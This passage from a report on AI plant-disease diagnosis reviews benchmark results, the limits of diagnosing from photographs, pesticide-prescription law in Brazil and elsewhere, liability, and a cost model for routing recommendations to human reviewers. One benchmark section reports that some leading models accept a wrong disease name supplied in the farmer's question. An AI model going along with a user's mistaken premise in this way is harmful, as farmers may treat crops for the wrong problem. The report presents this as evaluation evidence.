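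Gauba, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *AgMMU*, drew on consultations of the same kind and tested models with and without a choice of answers. GPT-4o averaged 85.3 per cent when choosing from a list and 17.8 per cent when producing the answer itself. The researchers removed questions where the expert seemed unsure or referred the user to a laboratory. This makes sense for a test that needs firm answers, but it also removes the cases where a specialist helps most by admitting that the photograph isn't enough.

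Later models also did better when choosing from a list than when naming the answer themselves. In *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?*, Ranario and Earles (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 62 per cent across 26 image collections with a list of options and 30 per cent without one. Classifiers trained separately for each collection scored over 95 per cent, but they were tested on pictures from the same collection.

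Alshehhi and colleagues provide more recent scores, from November 2026. Nearly half of their photographs of plants with a problem come from MIRAGE and another set of field pictures. They gave each model four names to choose from, mostly from the same crop. In a separate task, they named one problem and asked the model to mark it in the picture. The correct response was to mark nothing if the plant was healthy or the name was wrong. The results are in per cent.

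| Model | Right name out of four | Marked nothing on a healthy plant | Marked nothing for a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.8 | 92.5 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.2 | 92.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 39.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.8 | 43.4 | 26.5 |

The scores in the first column can't be compared with GPT-4.1's 43.9 per cent, because choosing from four options is much easier than naming the problem unaided. Farmers rarely supply four options, but they often supply one, by asking how to treat "the blight" on a leaf that has something else. The last column suggests that some leading models would accept the wrong name. Plausible names were the hardest to reject. When the wrong name was another problem of the same crop, the five models rejected it in between 7 and 65 per cent of cases. A model might behave differently in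 conversation than when asked to mark a region, but a reviewer should still be suspicious when the diagnosis first appears in the farmer's question. Cautious models can also reject correct names. Gemini marked nothing on 10.2 per cent of the plants that did have the named problem, compared with 1.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

### Facts outside the photograph

Many difficult diagnoses depend on information that a close-up of a leaf can't show. Herbicide injury is a common example. Fomesafen, the herbicide from the Chuzhou case, can cause brown spots that resemble a fungal disease, and drift of the herbicide 2,4-D twists tomato leaves much as some viruses do. The pattern of damage across the field usually reveals the cause. Drift is worst along the edge nearest the sprayed field and tends to damage weeds and other crops too, whereas few diseases attack several unrelated plants at once. Residue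 in a sprayer's tank does most harm where the operator started spraying. Spray records from the farm and its neighbours can then confirm that a herbicide was responsible.

Nutrient deficiencies also resemble disease. Which leaves turn yellow first is a clue to the cause. A plant short of nitrogen moves it from old leaves to new ones, so the oldest leaves yellow first. Iron doesn't move as easily, so a shortage appears in the youngest leaves. An agronomist would also ask what the farmer grew last season and what they spread on the field, and a laboratory can compare leaf and soil samples from healthy and unhealthy patches.

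Wilting often starts below ground. A tomato plant that wilts in dry soil needs water, but if it wilts because its roots are rotting in waterlogged soil, watering makes the rot worse. Digging up a plant to check its roots takes a few minutes. Healthy roots are pale and firm, rotten ones are brown and soft, and roots infected by root-knot nematodes (microscopic worms) have swellings.

A classifier may not cover a pest that is new to a region. Before the fall armyworm reached Africa in 2016, developers of a classifier for African maize would have had little reason to include it. Language models also do worse on unfamiliar problems. After Dongre and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on consultations, it identified up to 28.4 per cent of the species and diseases that appeared in its training data but only 14.6 per cent of those that did not. A local agronomist may not recognise a new pest either,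 but she can notice that it is unfamiliar and send a specimen to someone who can identify it.

Early symptoms are hard for both software and people to diagnose. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) studied a phone app that diagnoses two viral diseases of cassava (mosaic disease and brown streak disease) and green mite damage. On single leaves, the app correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of cases with moderate mosaic symptoms but only 37 per cent of those with mild symptoms. For mite damage, the figures were 80 and 23 per cent. A laboratory test or a second visit a week or two later may settle the diagnosis in such cases.

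A leaf can also have several problems at once. When researchers and extension officers in the study misjudged leaves with both brown streak and mite damage, most named only one of the two. The test contained only eight images with more than one problem, too few to show how common this mistake is.

Specialists lose much of their advantage when they have only the farmer's photograph. Mrisho and colleagues had experts diagnose 50 whole cassava plants in the field, then tested recognition on photographs of 300 leaves from those plants. The experts recognised brown streak on only 74 per cent of the leaves from plants diagnosed with it, and mite damage on 76 per cent. Several of the other leaves had no symptoms. If the farmer photographs a leaf like that, a reviewer can't correct the diagnosis, however much she knows about cassava.

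The app was considerably more accurate when it was shown more leaves. It recognised brown streak in none of 15 plants from one upper leaf, but in 11 of them from three upper and three lower leaves. For mosaic disease, the recognition rate rose from 53 to 93 per cent. Asking the farmer for six photographs may do more good than sending one photograph to a reviewer, and it costs far less.

More pictures can also cause more false alarms. The app correctly cleared about 90 per cent of single leaves without symptoms. If it flagged a plant whenever any of six leaves looked diseased, and its errors were independent, it would clear only 0.9^6, or 53 per cent, of healthy plants. Errors on leaves of the same plant are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would probably be higher, but a developer should measure it before asking for six leaves.

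### One cassava leaf with two possible causes

Suppose a farmer in coastal Tanzania sends a close-up of one cassava leaf with yellow blotches. The blotches could come from brown streak, a viral disease, or from mites, and even trained extension officers in the study often confused the two. If the plant has the virus, she should pull it up early and take no cuttings from it, because cassava is grown from stem cuttings and infected ones would spread the disease through next season's field. If it only has mites, she should keep it, since it can recover.

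A reviewer who can phone the farmer would first ask where on the cassava plant the blotched leaf was. Mite damage is most visible on the upper leaves, where brown streak virus often causes few or no symptoms. Blotches on the lower leaves only would therefore point to the virus. The farmer can also check the underside of the young leaves for mites, but finding some would not rule out the virus, because the two can occur together.

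Mrisho and colleagues compared the visual diagnoses of two cassava experts with laboratory tests on 75 plants. The experts recognised 35 of the 44 plants that tested positive for a brown streak virus (80 per cent) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 31 that tested negative (16 per cent). Most of the missed plants had few or no symptoms.

If one plant in five in the farmer's area had the virus, an expert of this standard who examined 100 plants would flag about 16 of the 20 infected ones and 13 of the 80 others. Only 16 of the 29 flagged plants, or 55 per cent, would be infected, so a farmer who pulled up all 29 would destroy 13 uninfected plants. If three plants in five had the virus, 88 per cent of the flagged plants would be infected. The same signs on a leaf can therefore justify different advice in different districts, and a reviewer needs to know how common the disease is locally as well as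 what it looks like.

The farmer could dig up one of the suspect plants and cut open its roots, where the virus often causes brown dead tissue. She loses that plant but learns something about the rest of the patch. A laboratory test is worth considering for plants that will supply next season's cuttings, because a wrong diagnosis there affects a whole new field. The diagnosis matters much less for a plant that she will harvest soon and not replant.

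### PlantVillage Nuru against researchers, extension officers and farmers

The case for skipping human review is stronger when the reviewer would be a generalist. Mrisho and colleagues compared Nuru with 60 people in Tanzania, using 170 photographs of cassava leaves. Each person had 15 seconds per projected photograph. The correct answer was the consensus of ten cassava experts. The average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

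| Group | With training on cassava pests and diseases | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 86 | 21 |
| Extension officers | 49 | 32 |
| Farmers | 23 | 12 |

Nuru's 2018 version averaged 40 per cent and its 2020 version 65 per cent. The newer version clearly beat the trained extension officers, who scored 49 per cent, but was 21 percentage points behind the trained researchers. Researchers without the cassava training scored only 21 per cent, so general scientific education did not help much.

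The test favoured the software in some ways. It consisted mainly of the three conditions Nuru was trained to recognise, and extension officers could not turn the leaf over or look at the rest of the plant. Nuru's developers helped run the study, and the experts who set the correct answers came from the institute that had labelled Nuru's training pictures. The trained researchers also worked at that institute, which may have raised their score. But Nuru had to diagnose from single leaves shown on a laptop screen, and it did much better with six leaves from a real plant.

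The comparison is six years old, and a good app in 2026 should beat a generalist on familiar diseases at least as easily as the 2020 app did. If a trained extension officer with the scores above replaced all of that app's diagnoses with his own, correct diagnoses would fall from 65 to 49 in 100. He could still improve the results if he knew which of the app's answers to distrust, but his low score on the photographs gives little reason to expect that, and people tend to accept a machine's answers too readily. He may still be very valuable on the farm itself.

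Training improves people's diagnoses slowly. In western Kenya, Mrisho and colleagues tested 30 extension officers before and after a course on cassava diseases, and their average score rose from 35 to 50 per cent. Using Nuru for two weeks afterwards added almost nothing to their scores. The course made hardly any difference to the scores of 50 farmers.

### How often specialists disagree

Specialists who know a crop well still disagree with each other fairly often. In the Tanzanian test, trained researchers agreed with the consensus of ten experts on an average of 86 per cent of the photographs. They had only 15 seconds for each one and might have agreed more often with extra time.

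Alshehhi and colleagues had a plant pathologist with more than eight years of diagnostic experience check their benchmark. The pathologist saw each photograph with the name of one problem, without knowing whether that name was the benchmark's label. The pathologist could see the labelled problem in 81.8 per cent of 159 photographs. In the others, the label may be wrong, the picture may not show the symptom well enough, or the pathologist may have been mistaken. No laboratory results are available to show which.

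This makes a score of 80 or 85 per cent on such a benchmark difficult to interpret. Some of the errors counted against the model may be errors in the labels. A model can also pick up clues from the list of names it chooses from. When Alshehhi and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank image, a model they had trained on such lists still chose correctly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

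How often experts agree with a laboratory test depends heavily on the disease. The two cassava experts' diagnoses matched the virus test on 81 per cent of plants for brown streak and 95 per cent for mosaic disease, which has much clearer symptoms. A reviewer's record on one disease is therefore a poor guide to how they will do on another, even on the same crop.

Plant clinics offer another way to study human advisers. In Plantwise, a programme led by the agricultural organisation CABI, farmers bring samples to local clinics, where trained "plant doctors" examine them and record the symptoms, diagnosis and recommendation on a form. Specialists can later check these forms for errors, such as a fungicide prescribed for an insect or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the recorded symptoms. But by then the sample is gone, and a plant doctor who mistakes mite damage for a virus may write down symptoms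 that fit the virus, in which case the form would pass the check. Anyone comparing an app with human advisers should send at least some of the plants to a laboratory and judge both the app and the advisers by the result.

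## Finding out where the law requires a qualified person

Some countries require a qualified person to sign certain crop advice, however accurate the software that produced it. These rules mostly concern pesticides. Brazil requires a signed prescription for nearly every pesticide sale, while the European Union only requires advisers to hold a training certificate. Anyone setting up a service needs to know which of its answers these rules cover, because the service must either pay for a qualified reviewer for those answers or not give them.

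### Brazil's agronomic prescription

According to *Agronomic Recommendation Is a Tool for Managing Phytosanitary Risks in Brazil* (Rangel, 2025), agronomists in the state of Rio Grande do Sul created the agronomic prescription (*receituário agronômico*) in 1974, inspired by the medical prescription. Retailers may now sell pesticides to users only on a prescription from a legally qualified professional, under *Lei nº 14.785, de 27 de dezembro de 2023* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023). An implementing decree can make exceptions, but the government had not issued one when the Paraná state prosecutor Giovani Ferri prepared his seminar slides, *Agrotóxicos* (Ferri, 2026). He warns of conflicts between the new law and a 2002 decree written for the old one.

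The requirement has gaps. *Lei nº 15.070, de 23 de dezembro de 2024* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2024) removes bioinputs, such as microbes that control pests, from the pesticide law, which never covered fertiliser plans. Because the check happens at sale, a farmer who asks a chatbot how to use a product already in the shed may never deal with a professional.

Confea, the federal council that regulates engineers and agronomists, allows only registered agronomists and forestry engineers to prescribe under *Resolução nº 1.149, de 28 de março de 2025* (Confea, 2025). The resolution requires each prescription to be based on a technical diagnosis, which means identifying the pest from signs or symptoms, with laboratory results as optional support. An agronomist may also prescribe before a pest appears, but must justify this with technical data and the history of the area. The prescription form records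 the diagnosis, the farm's coordinates, the product and quantity, and how long to wait before harvesting or re-entering the field.

Prescriptions issued online must meet the same criteria as those given in person. The agronomist must guarantee that the diagnosis or technical justification is valid. The software must verify the agronomist's identity, give each prescription a unique record once the form is complete and closed, and produce reports that inspectors can trace.

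Suppose a soybean grower uploads photographs of spotted leaves, and an app suggests that the cause is rust and recommends a fungicide. The resolution does not prohibit the app from filling in the form, but an agronomist then has to decide whether the photographs and the field's history support rust, check the product against its label, and sign under her own login. If the app issued the form in her name as soon as its classifier's score passed a threshold, the prescription would carry her signature even though she had not made a diagnosis.

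The resolution also lets agronomists prescribe a product off-label, for a pest that its leaflet does not list. The agronomist takes full responsibility, explains the scientific and practical grounds, and checks that the health agency Anvisa's monograph on the ingredient covers the crop. Rangel defends this freedom because many minor crops have few registered products. He gives the example of using products authorised for other crops against moniliasis, a fungal disease of cocoa. That seems to go further than the resolution, which relaxes the rule on pests but not the one on crops.

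### Whether someone must visit the field

Confea's resolution does not expressly require a visit, but federal prosecutors argue that the law requires one, according to Clic Portela's *MPF recomenda fim da prescrição remota de agrotóxicos por técnicos agrícolas*. The articles of Law 14.785 on prescriptions do not mention a visit, so this is an interpretation, but a reviewer can't safely ignore it. Ferri quotes two legal textbooks that support it. According to one, a field inspection is indispensable because the professional can see the neighbouring crops, the slope of the land and any springs that need protection.

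The prosecutors targeted a rule of the CFTA, the federal council of agricultural technicians. The CFTA regulates prescribing by its own members, although Confea reserves prescribing for agronomists and forestry engineers. State rules complicate this further. Confea's *Ofício à Secretaria de Agricultura do Estado do Rio de Janeiro* (2024), a draft letter, congratulates that state's agriculture secretary on insisting on a signature from one of those two professions. A service that plans to have technicians sign should check each state's rules.

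The CFTA's Resolution 64 of October 2025, which Ferri reproduces in part, recommends how a technician should prescribe without a visit:

- know the property already, from earlier visits, reports or official records
- obtain detailed evidence, such as photographs with coordinates, video, sensor data or samples
- verify the user's identity and avoid relying on a verbal description alone
- record why nobody visited, and mark the prescription as remote
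- support the user during spraying and monitor the result

Technicians should prescribe remotely only where not visiting doesn't compromise safety or pest control. Even if the CFTA withdraws the rule, the list is a useful minimum for an AI service, and one close-up photo and a typed question fall well short of it.

The prosecutors recommended that the CFTA repeal its rule and inspect remote prescriptions from the past two years, and gave it ten days to respond. The recommendation is not a court order. Clic Portela reports that investigators in Rio Grande do Sul had found professionals who issued thousands of prescriptions in a year. Someone who signs 5,000 a year has 24 minutes for each, assuming 250 eight-hour days. That is enough time for a careful desk review but not for a farm visit, so the volume alone is weak evidence of a violation unless the law requires a visit. It is harder to explain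 why some prescriptions were for coffee, cocoa and cotton, which are rare or absent in the state.

### The proposal to narrow the resolution

Confea's resolution also met resistance from agronomists. In November 2025 the coordinators of the regional councils' agronomy chambers proposed rewriting most of it. Their proposal, *Proposta CCEAGRO nº 11/2025* (Confea, 2025), passed with 25 votes in favour and none against. The coordinators argued that Confea may regulate how professionals work but not how people sell and use pesticides.

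The proposal would keep the core of the resolution. Only agronomists and forestry engineers could prescribe, and they would still need a diagnosis. Several other duties would change:

| Subject | Resolution of March 2025 | Proposal of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| After the sale | Monitor the product's effects and support the user during application and, where applicable, after harvest | Advise on the effects and help the user interpret the prescription |
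| Prevention | Allowed with a technical justification | Allowed only after federal regulation, and subject to state law |
| Off-label use | Allowed on the agronomist's responsibility | Section deleted; departing from the label becomes an offence |
| Online | Covers both sales and prescriptions | Covers prescriptions only, still to the in-person standard |

The coordinators objected to "monitoring" because it shifts responsibility from the user to the professional. They have a point, since an agronomist who signs 20 prescriptions a day can't monitor 20 fields. But following up on a treatment is how a reviewer learns that a diagnosis was wrong, and a service that stops following up loses its best evidence of its mistakes.

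The proposal went to Confea's committee on ethics and professional practice, and Confea does not appear to have published a decision. Ferri was still quoting the original wording in 2026, including the duty to monitor, so it was probably still in force. In Confea's *Proposta 21* (2025), the chambers also pressed for a role in the commission on the decree that will implement the pesticide law. That decree could settle some of the same disputes. Until then, a service should plan for the stricter version.

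### Signing without checking in Brazil

The regional councils can discipline an agronomist who signs whatever the software drafts if she prescribes without an adequate diagnosis or issues prescriptions merely to make sales. She can also be liable for damage if someone proves that the prescription was wrong or that she was negligent, reckless or incompetent. She may also face prosecution.

Ferri cites a 2021 case before Brazil's Superior Court of Justice. An agronomist had prescribed pesticides for use during a sanitary break, a period when growers must keep fields free of a crop so that its pests or diseases die out. The decision treated him as responsible for the offence whether or not anyone applied the products, because his expertise and his prescription gave him control over what happened. The case arose under the old pesticide law, but it shows that arguing that someone else did the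 spraying may not help much. Blaming software for the draft would probably help no more, since the agronomist has the training to reject it.

### California, Quebec and the European Union

Rules elsewhere cover less or leave more to the adviser. None of those in the table forbids software to prepare a draft.

| Place | When a qualified person is needed | Who signs | Risks of signing without checking |
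|---|---|---|---|
| California | For a pesticide recommendation for a particular property | A licensed pest control adviser | Fines, loss of licence, a claim from the grower |
| Quebec | Before a farmer buys or uses certain high-risk pesticides | An agronomist who belongs to the professional order | Disciplinary action, a claim from the farmer |
| EU, under Directive 2009/128/EC | For professional advice on pest management and safe pesticide use | The directive requires a certificate, not a signature | National penalties, loss of the certificate, claims under national law |
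| France | For advice to professional users on applying pesticides | A certified adviser working for an approved business puts the advice in writing | Loss of certification or approval, penalties, claims |

California's Food and Agricultural Code defines a recommendation as advice about a particular application on a particular piece of property, so "spray your north block with this product on Friday" counts, but a general explanation of how to control aphids does not. The adviser must put the recommendation in writing, sign and date it, and give it to the grower before the application. The recommendation lists the pest, crop, location, product and dose, and includes a warning of possible damage. The adviser also certifies that she has considered alternatives that would reduce harm to the environment. That certification is false if she only clicked "approve" on an AI draft, even if the product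 is right.

Growers in California may decide for themselves what to spray, although the most hazardous products require a county permit. A grower who follows a chatbot's advice might therefore not break any rule on recommendations. It is less clear whether the chatbot's operator needs an adviser's licence, because lawmakers wrote the code with human advisers in mind. An operator could avoid the problem by offering only general information, or by sending every recommendation for a specific field to a licensed adviser.

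Quebec singles out a few products. Since 2018 a farmer who wants to use the herbicide atrazine, for instance, has needed an agronomist's written justification, and a prescription to show the retailer. Quebec later extended the requirement to seeds coated with neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. In the justification, the agronomist describes the pest problem, assesses other ways of dealing with it and explains why the pesticide is necessary. Software can collect the field records and write a first version. But an agronomist who never considered the alternatives has not done the work that the document exists to record. (Nutrient plans can also need an agronomist's signature in Quebec, so an operator there should not check the pesticide rules alone.)

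The EU directive is much looser. Member states must train and certify professional users, distributors and advisers, and distributors must have certified staff available to inform customers at the time of sale. The directive's definition of an adviser includes private consultants, public services and retailers. It does not require a signature on each recommendation, and it predates systems that advise farmers without a person involved, so an operator has to check national law.

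### When the adviser also sells the product

France went further and tried to separate pesticide advice from sales. From January 2021, a business that sold pesticides could not also advise farmers on which ones to use, because an adviser whose employer profits from pesticide sales has a reason to recommend spraying. Critics replied that the affected cooperatives and dealers were often the advisers who knew the farms best.

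A law of August 2025, known as the *loi Duplomb*, reversed much of this. It allows distributors to advise again but keeps the ban for manufacturers. It also made the periodic strategic advice on reducing pesticide use optional. A French cooperative that sells fungicides can therefore offer an AI assistant backed by its own certified advisers, but a fungicide manufacturer that recommended products for individual fields would risk breaking the ban. The details depend on certification rules and decrees, which an operator should check before launch.

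A licensed reviewer can still have a conflict of interest. Many of California's licensed advisers work for companies that sell pesticides, which the law allows. If a retailer owns the software and employs the reviewer, the software's advice and the review may both favour a purchase, and the reviewer is less likely to ask whether the farmer needs to spray at all. An operator can reduce this risk by paying reviewers a salary without sales commission and recording how often they recommend no treatment.

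### How the EU AI Act treats crop advice

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but systems that give crop advice are not normally high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services, but not agricultural advice. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. That could apply to software that stops a spraying robot when a person walks in front of it, but not to an app that recommends which fungicide to buy.

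For most crop assistants, the main duty under the Act is to tell users they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An operator therefore can't cite the Act as a reason to employ an agronomist or treat compliance with it as proof that the advice meets pesticide law.

### Who bears the loss

When advice fails, the farmer bears the loss first. To recover it, she usually has to show that someone owed her a duty, fell short of it and caused the damage. Causation is often the hardest part, because drought, residue in the sprayer or a mistake in mixing can also kill a crop. A saved conversation proves what the software recommended, but it doesn't prove what was actually put in the sprayer tank.

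An adviser who signs a recommendation can be held liable for it. Daren Coppock, who heads the Agricultural Retailers Association, a US trade group, said in CropLife's *AI As a Human Tool, Not Standalone Option in Agriculture* that if a retailer's representative uses AI for a recommendation that goes wrong, "I'm still liable because my name is on that recommendation". He was not citing a court ruling, but his statement fits the usual principle that professionals are responsible for the tools they choose.

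Retailers can be liable even when an agronomist has signed the prescription. In a 2025 Brazilian case that Ferri cites, a shop sold a vegetable grower a product restricted to maize. The grower lost his crop and could not replant for some time. An agronomist had signed the prescription, but the appeal court held the seller solely responsible and noted that the grower lacked technical knowledge. Ferri lists the case under agronomists' liability, although the passage he quotes places liability on the shop.

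Brazil's pesticide law makes the user responsible if he departs from the prescription or the manufacturer's instructions. When several parties are responsible for harm to the environment or to third parties, they are jointly liable. Suppose a bad prescription and careless spraying together destroy 60,000 reais' worth of a neighbour's vegetables. The neighbour can claim the full sum from either the agronomist or the sprayer, and whoever pays then has to recover a share from the other. Ferri lists a far larger award, of 2.9 million reais, against those responsible for herbicide drift onto a eucalyptus plantation.

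Developers are harder to hold liable. The Brazilian pesticide law assigns liability to professionals, users, sellers and manufacturers, but has no category for a company whose software gave the advice. A farmer would have to rely on her contract with the company or on general civil or consumer law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. A farm worker poisoned by a wrong dose could claim under it, but a commercial grower could not claim for a lost field of sesame.

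Adding a reviewer can change who bears a loss as well as reduce it. If the developer's contract makes a freelance agronomist responsible for every answer but pays her for only one minute on each, she is liable for errors she had no real chance to catch. The farmer can sue her, but her review does little to protect the crop. A reviewer offered such terms should ask whether she may block an answer, whether she sees the original question, and whether her insurance covers recommendations drafted by AI.

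### What a disclaimer changes

A disclaimer can limit what a customer recovers from the company that wrote it, depending on the country and on whether the customer counts as a consumer. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses only where the term is reasonable. Brazilian consumer law voids many clauses that free a supplier from liability, but farmers do not always count as consumers.

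How the company presents the disclaimer also matters. A farmer may not notice small print, as happened in Chuzhou, and a court may give it little weight if the same screen offers an exact dose for the farmer's own field. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, even though the correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website. The ruling came from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a link to the right information may not protect an operator from liability for a wrong answer.

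A disclaimer has no effect on people who never agreed to it, such as a neighbour whose crop dies from drift or a worker who falls ill. It also cannot replace a signature that the law requires. A Brazilian retailer still needs a prescription even if the app's advice is labelled "informational", and a Californian adviser remains responsible for a recommendation she signed even if the software's terms require her to verify everything. Such terms may weaken her position, because they show that the developer had warned her to check.

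## Deciding which recommendations go to a reviewer

The operator of an advisory service must send a recommendation for review when the law requires an agronomist's signature. For all other advice, the operator has to decide whether a recommendation is worth a reviewer's time, which depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much damage an error would do and what the farmer would lose by waiting.

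### A rule for one recommendation

Let p be the chance that a recommendation contains a harmful error, d the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, and L the loss that the correction prevents. The expected loss is p × L without a review and p × (1 − d) × L with one, so a review reduces the expected loss by p × d × L.

Against that saving stand the price of the reviewer's time, the cost of the delay and the damage from right answers that the reviewer changes for the worse. Review pays when:

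p × d × L > cost of the review + expected cost of delay + expected loss from spoiled answers

The last term is the chance that the answer was right, times the chance that the reviewer makes it wrong, times the resulting loss.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use a similar formula for decisions such as fraud checks. It accounts for the reviewer's mistakes but not for delay, which a farm can't ignore. They also derive a break-even price per review for a whole routing policy, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes. This price is the fall in expected losses per case divided by the share of cases that go to a person. If routing reduces expected losses by 10 yuan per question and 5 per cent of questions go to a reviewer, each review can cost up to 200 yuan.

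### A herbicide and an irrigation question

Suppose an app recommends a herbicide for a whole field, and the wrong product would cost the farmer 150,000 yuan, the widely repeated estimate for the Chuzhou loss. If 1 per cent of such recommendations are harmful, and the reviewer corrects 70 per cent of those, the expected saving per review is 0.01 × 0.7 × 150,000, or 1,050 yuan. If a review costs 50 yuan, that saving is 21 times its cost.

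Now suppose another farmer asks when to irrigate, and a wrong answer would cost 500 yuan. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong and the reviewer corrects half of those, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × 500, or 12.50 yuan. Even a reviewer who corrected every error would save only 25 yuan on average, half the cost of the review.

The next table shows results under different assumptions. The last column is the expected saving minus the 50-yuan cost of review and the cost of delay. It leaves out spoiled answers.

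| Case | p | d | Cost of delay (yuan) | Expected saving (yuan) | Net result (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide | 1% | 70% | 0 | 1,050 | +1,000 |
| Herbicide | 1% | 30% | 0 | 450 | +400 |
| Herbicide | 0.1% | 70% | 0 | 105 | +55 |
| Herbicide | 0.1% | 30% | 0 | 45 | −5 |
| Herbicide | 1% | 70% | 1,500 | 1,050 | −500 |
| Irrigation | 5% | 50% | 0 | 12.50 | −37.50 |
| Irrigation | 20% | 50% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
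| Irrigation | 5% | 50% | 20 | 12.50 | −57.50 |

If the reviewer corrects 70 per cent of errors and causes no delay, the herbicide review is worth its cost as long as at least one recommendation in 2,100 is harmful. This low threshold is reassuring because nobody has measured well how often such advice is harmful. The result is far more sensitive to delay. If waiting costs the farmer 1 per cent of the crop's value on average, the review does more harm than good.

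Review can also lose money overall if reviewers change right answers to worse ones. A reviewer who replaces 5 per cent of the right recommendations with a weaker product, losing 3,000 yuan each time, costs farmers about 150 yuan per review. If a reviewer who doesn't know herbicides turned 1 per cent of the right answers into ones that kill the crop, the expected loss would be 1,485 yuan per review, more than the review saves.

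The expected saving also depends on the size of the farm. The Chuzhou field covered 10 hectares. On half a hectare of the same crop, L would be 7,500 yuan and the expected saving 52.50 yuan, barely more than the review costs. Choosing cases by money alone will therefore send the reviewer mostly to large farms, although losing half a hectare of crops can be much worse for a poor household. An operator with a public mission can correct for this by giving more weight to losses that a household can't absorb.

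### What waiting costs the farmer

A farmer who has to wait for a reviewer may meanwhile act on worse advice. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 maize farmers in Ghana who had tried Pezego, an assistant whose drafts extension officers check. Before they had the app, 24 had responded to pests by buying sprays from a local shop without advice, and 19 had travelled to find an extension officer (farmers could name more than one response). Fourteen usually got a recommendation the same day and 12 within one or two days, while the other ten waited longer or never got one. Of 30 extension officers, 25 said they normally took no more than 24 hours.

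In the herbicide case, review can lose money if some farmers follow the shop's advice instead of waiting for the reviewer. Suppose one farmer in ten does this, and the shop's advice is harmful 5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the app's. The review then helps only nine farmers in ten, so it saves 945 yuan. The shop's worse advice adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.04 × 150,000, or 600 yuan. After the 50 yuan cost of the review, the net gain is 295 yuan. If two farmers in ten don't wait, there is a net loss of 410 yuan. On these assumptions, review saves money only if fewer than about one farmer in seven goes ahead without it.

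Waiting for a reviewer may also make the farmer miss the right time to spray. Many herbicides work best on small weeds, some fungicides have to be on the leaf before rain brings the infection, and wind can make spraying impossible for days. A six-hour wait does no harm if the farmer plans to spray later in the week, but it may do a lot of harm if the farmer has already filled the tank. The service should therefore ask when the farmer intends to act and treat the answer as the reviewer's deadline.

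The review process also needs a default for when no reviewer replies in time, either to send the recommendation or to withhold it. For a whole-field herbicide, both options carry risk, but withholding is usually better because a day's delay rarely does as much harm as killing the crop.

For advice to use an insecticide at the label dose against a fast-spreading pest, the better default is usually to send the answer without waiting for review. Even when the service holds an answer, it can immediately send the harmless part, such as how to inspect the field and which products would kill the crop. The warning about products helps even a farmer who goes to the shop before the review is finished.

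Reusing approved answers avoids some of the wait for review. Pezego stores recommendations that officers have approved and serves one again if the crop, pest and growth stage match exactly and a similarity score reaches 0.83. In a simulation with 1,240 made-up pest reports, 59.6 per cent matched a stored recommendation. Location makes up 60 per cent of the score and the description of the damage 40 per cent, so a report with a perfect location score can match even if the similarity between the descriptions is only about 0.58. A service that copies this method should check how much the damage can differ before the stored answer becomes wrong, and should discard stored answers when a product's approval changes.

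### A triage table

Most operators won't estimate p, d and L for every question, but they can sort common types of advice in advance. L is higher when the consequences are serious or the farmer can't reverse the action. Uncertainty about the crop, the diagnosis or the field raises p. The time available determines how much harm a delay would do. The routes below are a starting point, and local conditions can change them.

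| Recommendation | Harm if wrong | Can the farmer reverse it? | Uncertainty | Time available | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide over a whole field | Loss of the season's crop | No | High for minor crops | Usually days | Review before sending |
| Pulling up plants that may have a virus | Loss of healthy plants, or spread of the virus | No | High with one photograph | Days | More photographs, then review |
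| Insecticide against a fast-spreading pest | Further damage, a wasted spray | Partly | Moderate | Hours to two days | Label check by software; review if a reviewer can meet the deadline |
| One of several nitrogen doses | Some yield or money | Partly, with the next dose | Depends on field data | Days | Ask for missing facts, answer, sample audit |
| When to irrigate | Usually small | Often, at the next irrigation | Low to moderate | Hours | Answer, sample audit |
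| How a disease spreads | Small | Yes | Low | No deadline | Answer, sample audit |

Broad topic lists are less useful. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) classes six topics as high-risk: pesticide doses, disease misdiagnosis, food safety, eligibility for government schemes, extreme weather and spending on inputs. Its workflow retrieves evidence, judges whether there is enough, and then answers, refuses or passes the question to a person. The evidence check is sensible, but the listed topics cover much of what farmers ask, and software can't recognise a misdiagnosis from the question's topic.

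An operator might let a language model assign the risk level instead. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Qwen rated the risk as critical more often than the true frequency of the dangerous disease justified. Such ratings would fill a reviewer's queue with false alarms. The researchers recommend comparing a model's risk ratings with known disease frequencies before the ratings trigger any action.

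### Fixed triggers

Some signs should stop an answer however confident the system is. Software can deal with some of them alone.

| Trigger | What software can check | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Product not approved for the crop | The whole question, against a current register | Block the product and look for an approved one |
| Dose above the label | The whole question, by arithmetic | Block the dose and recalculate |
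| Possible quarantine pest | Whether the name is on the official list | Send to a specialist and follow the reporting rules |
| Possible poisoning | Words that suggest exposure or symptoms | Show emergency contacts at once |

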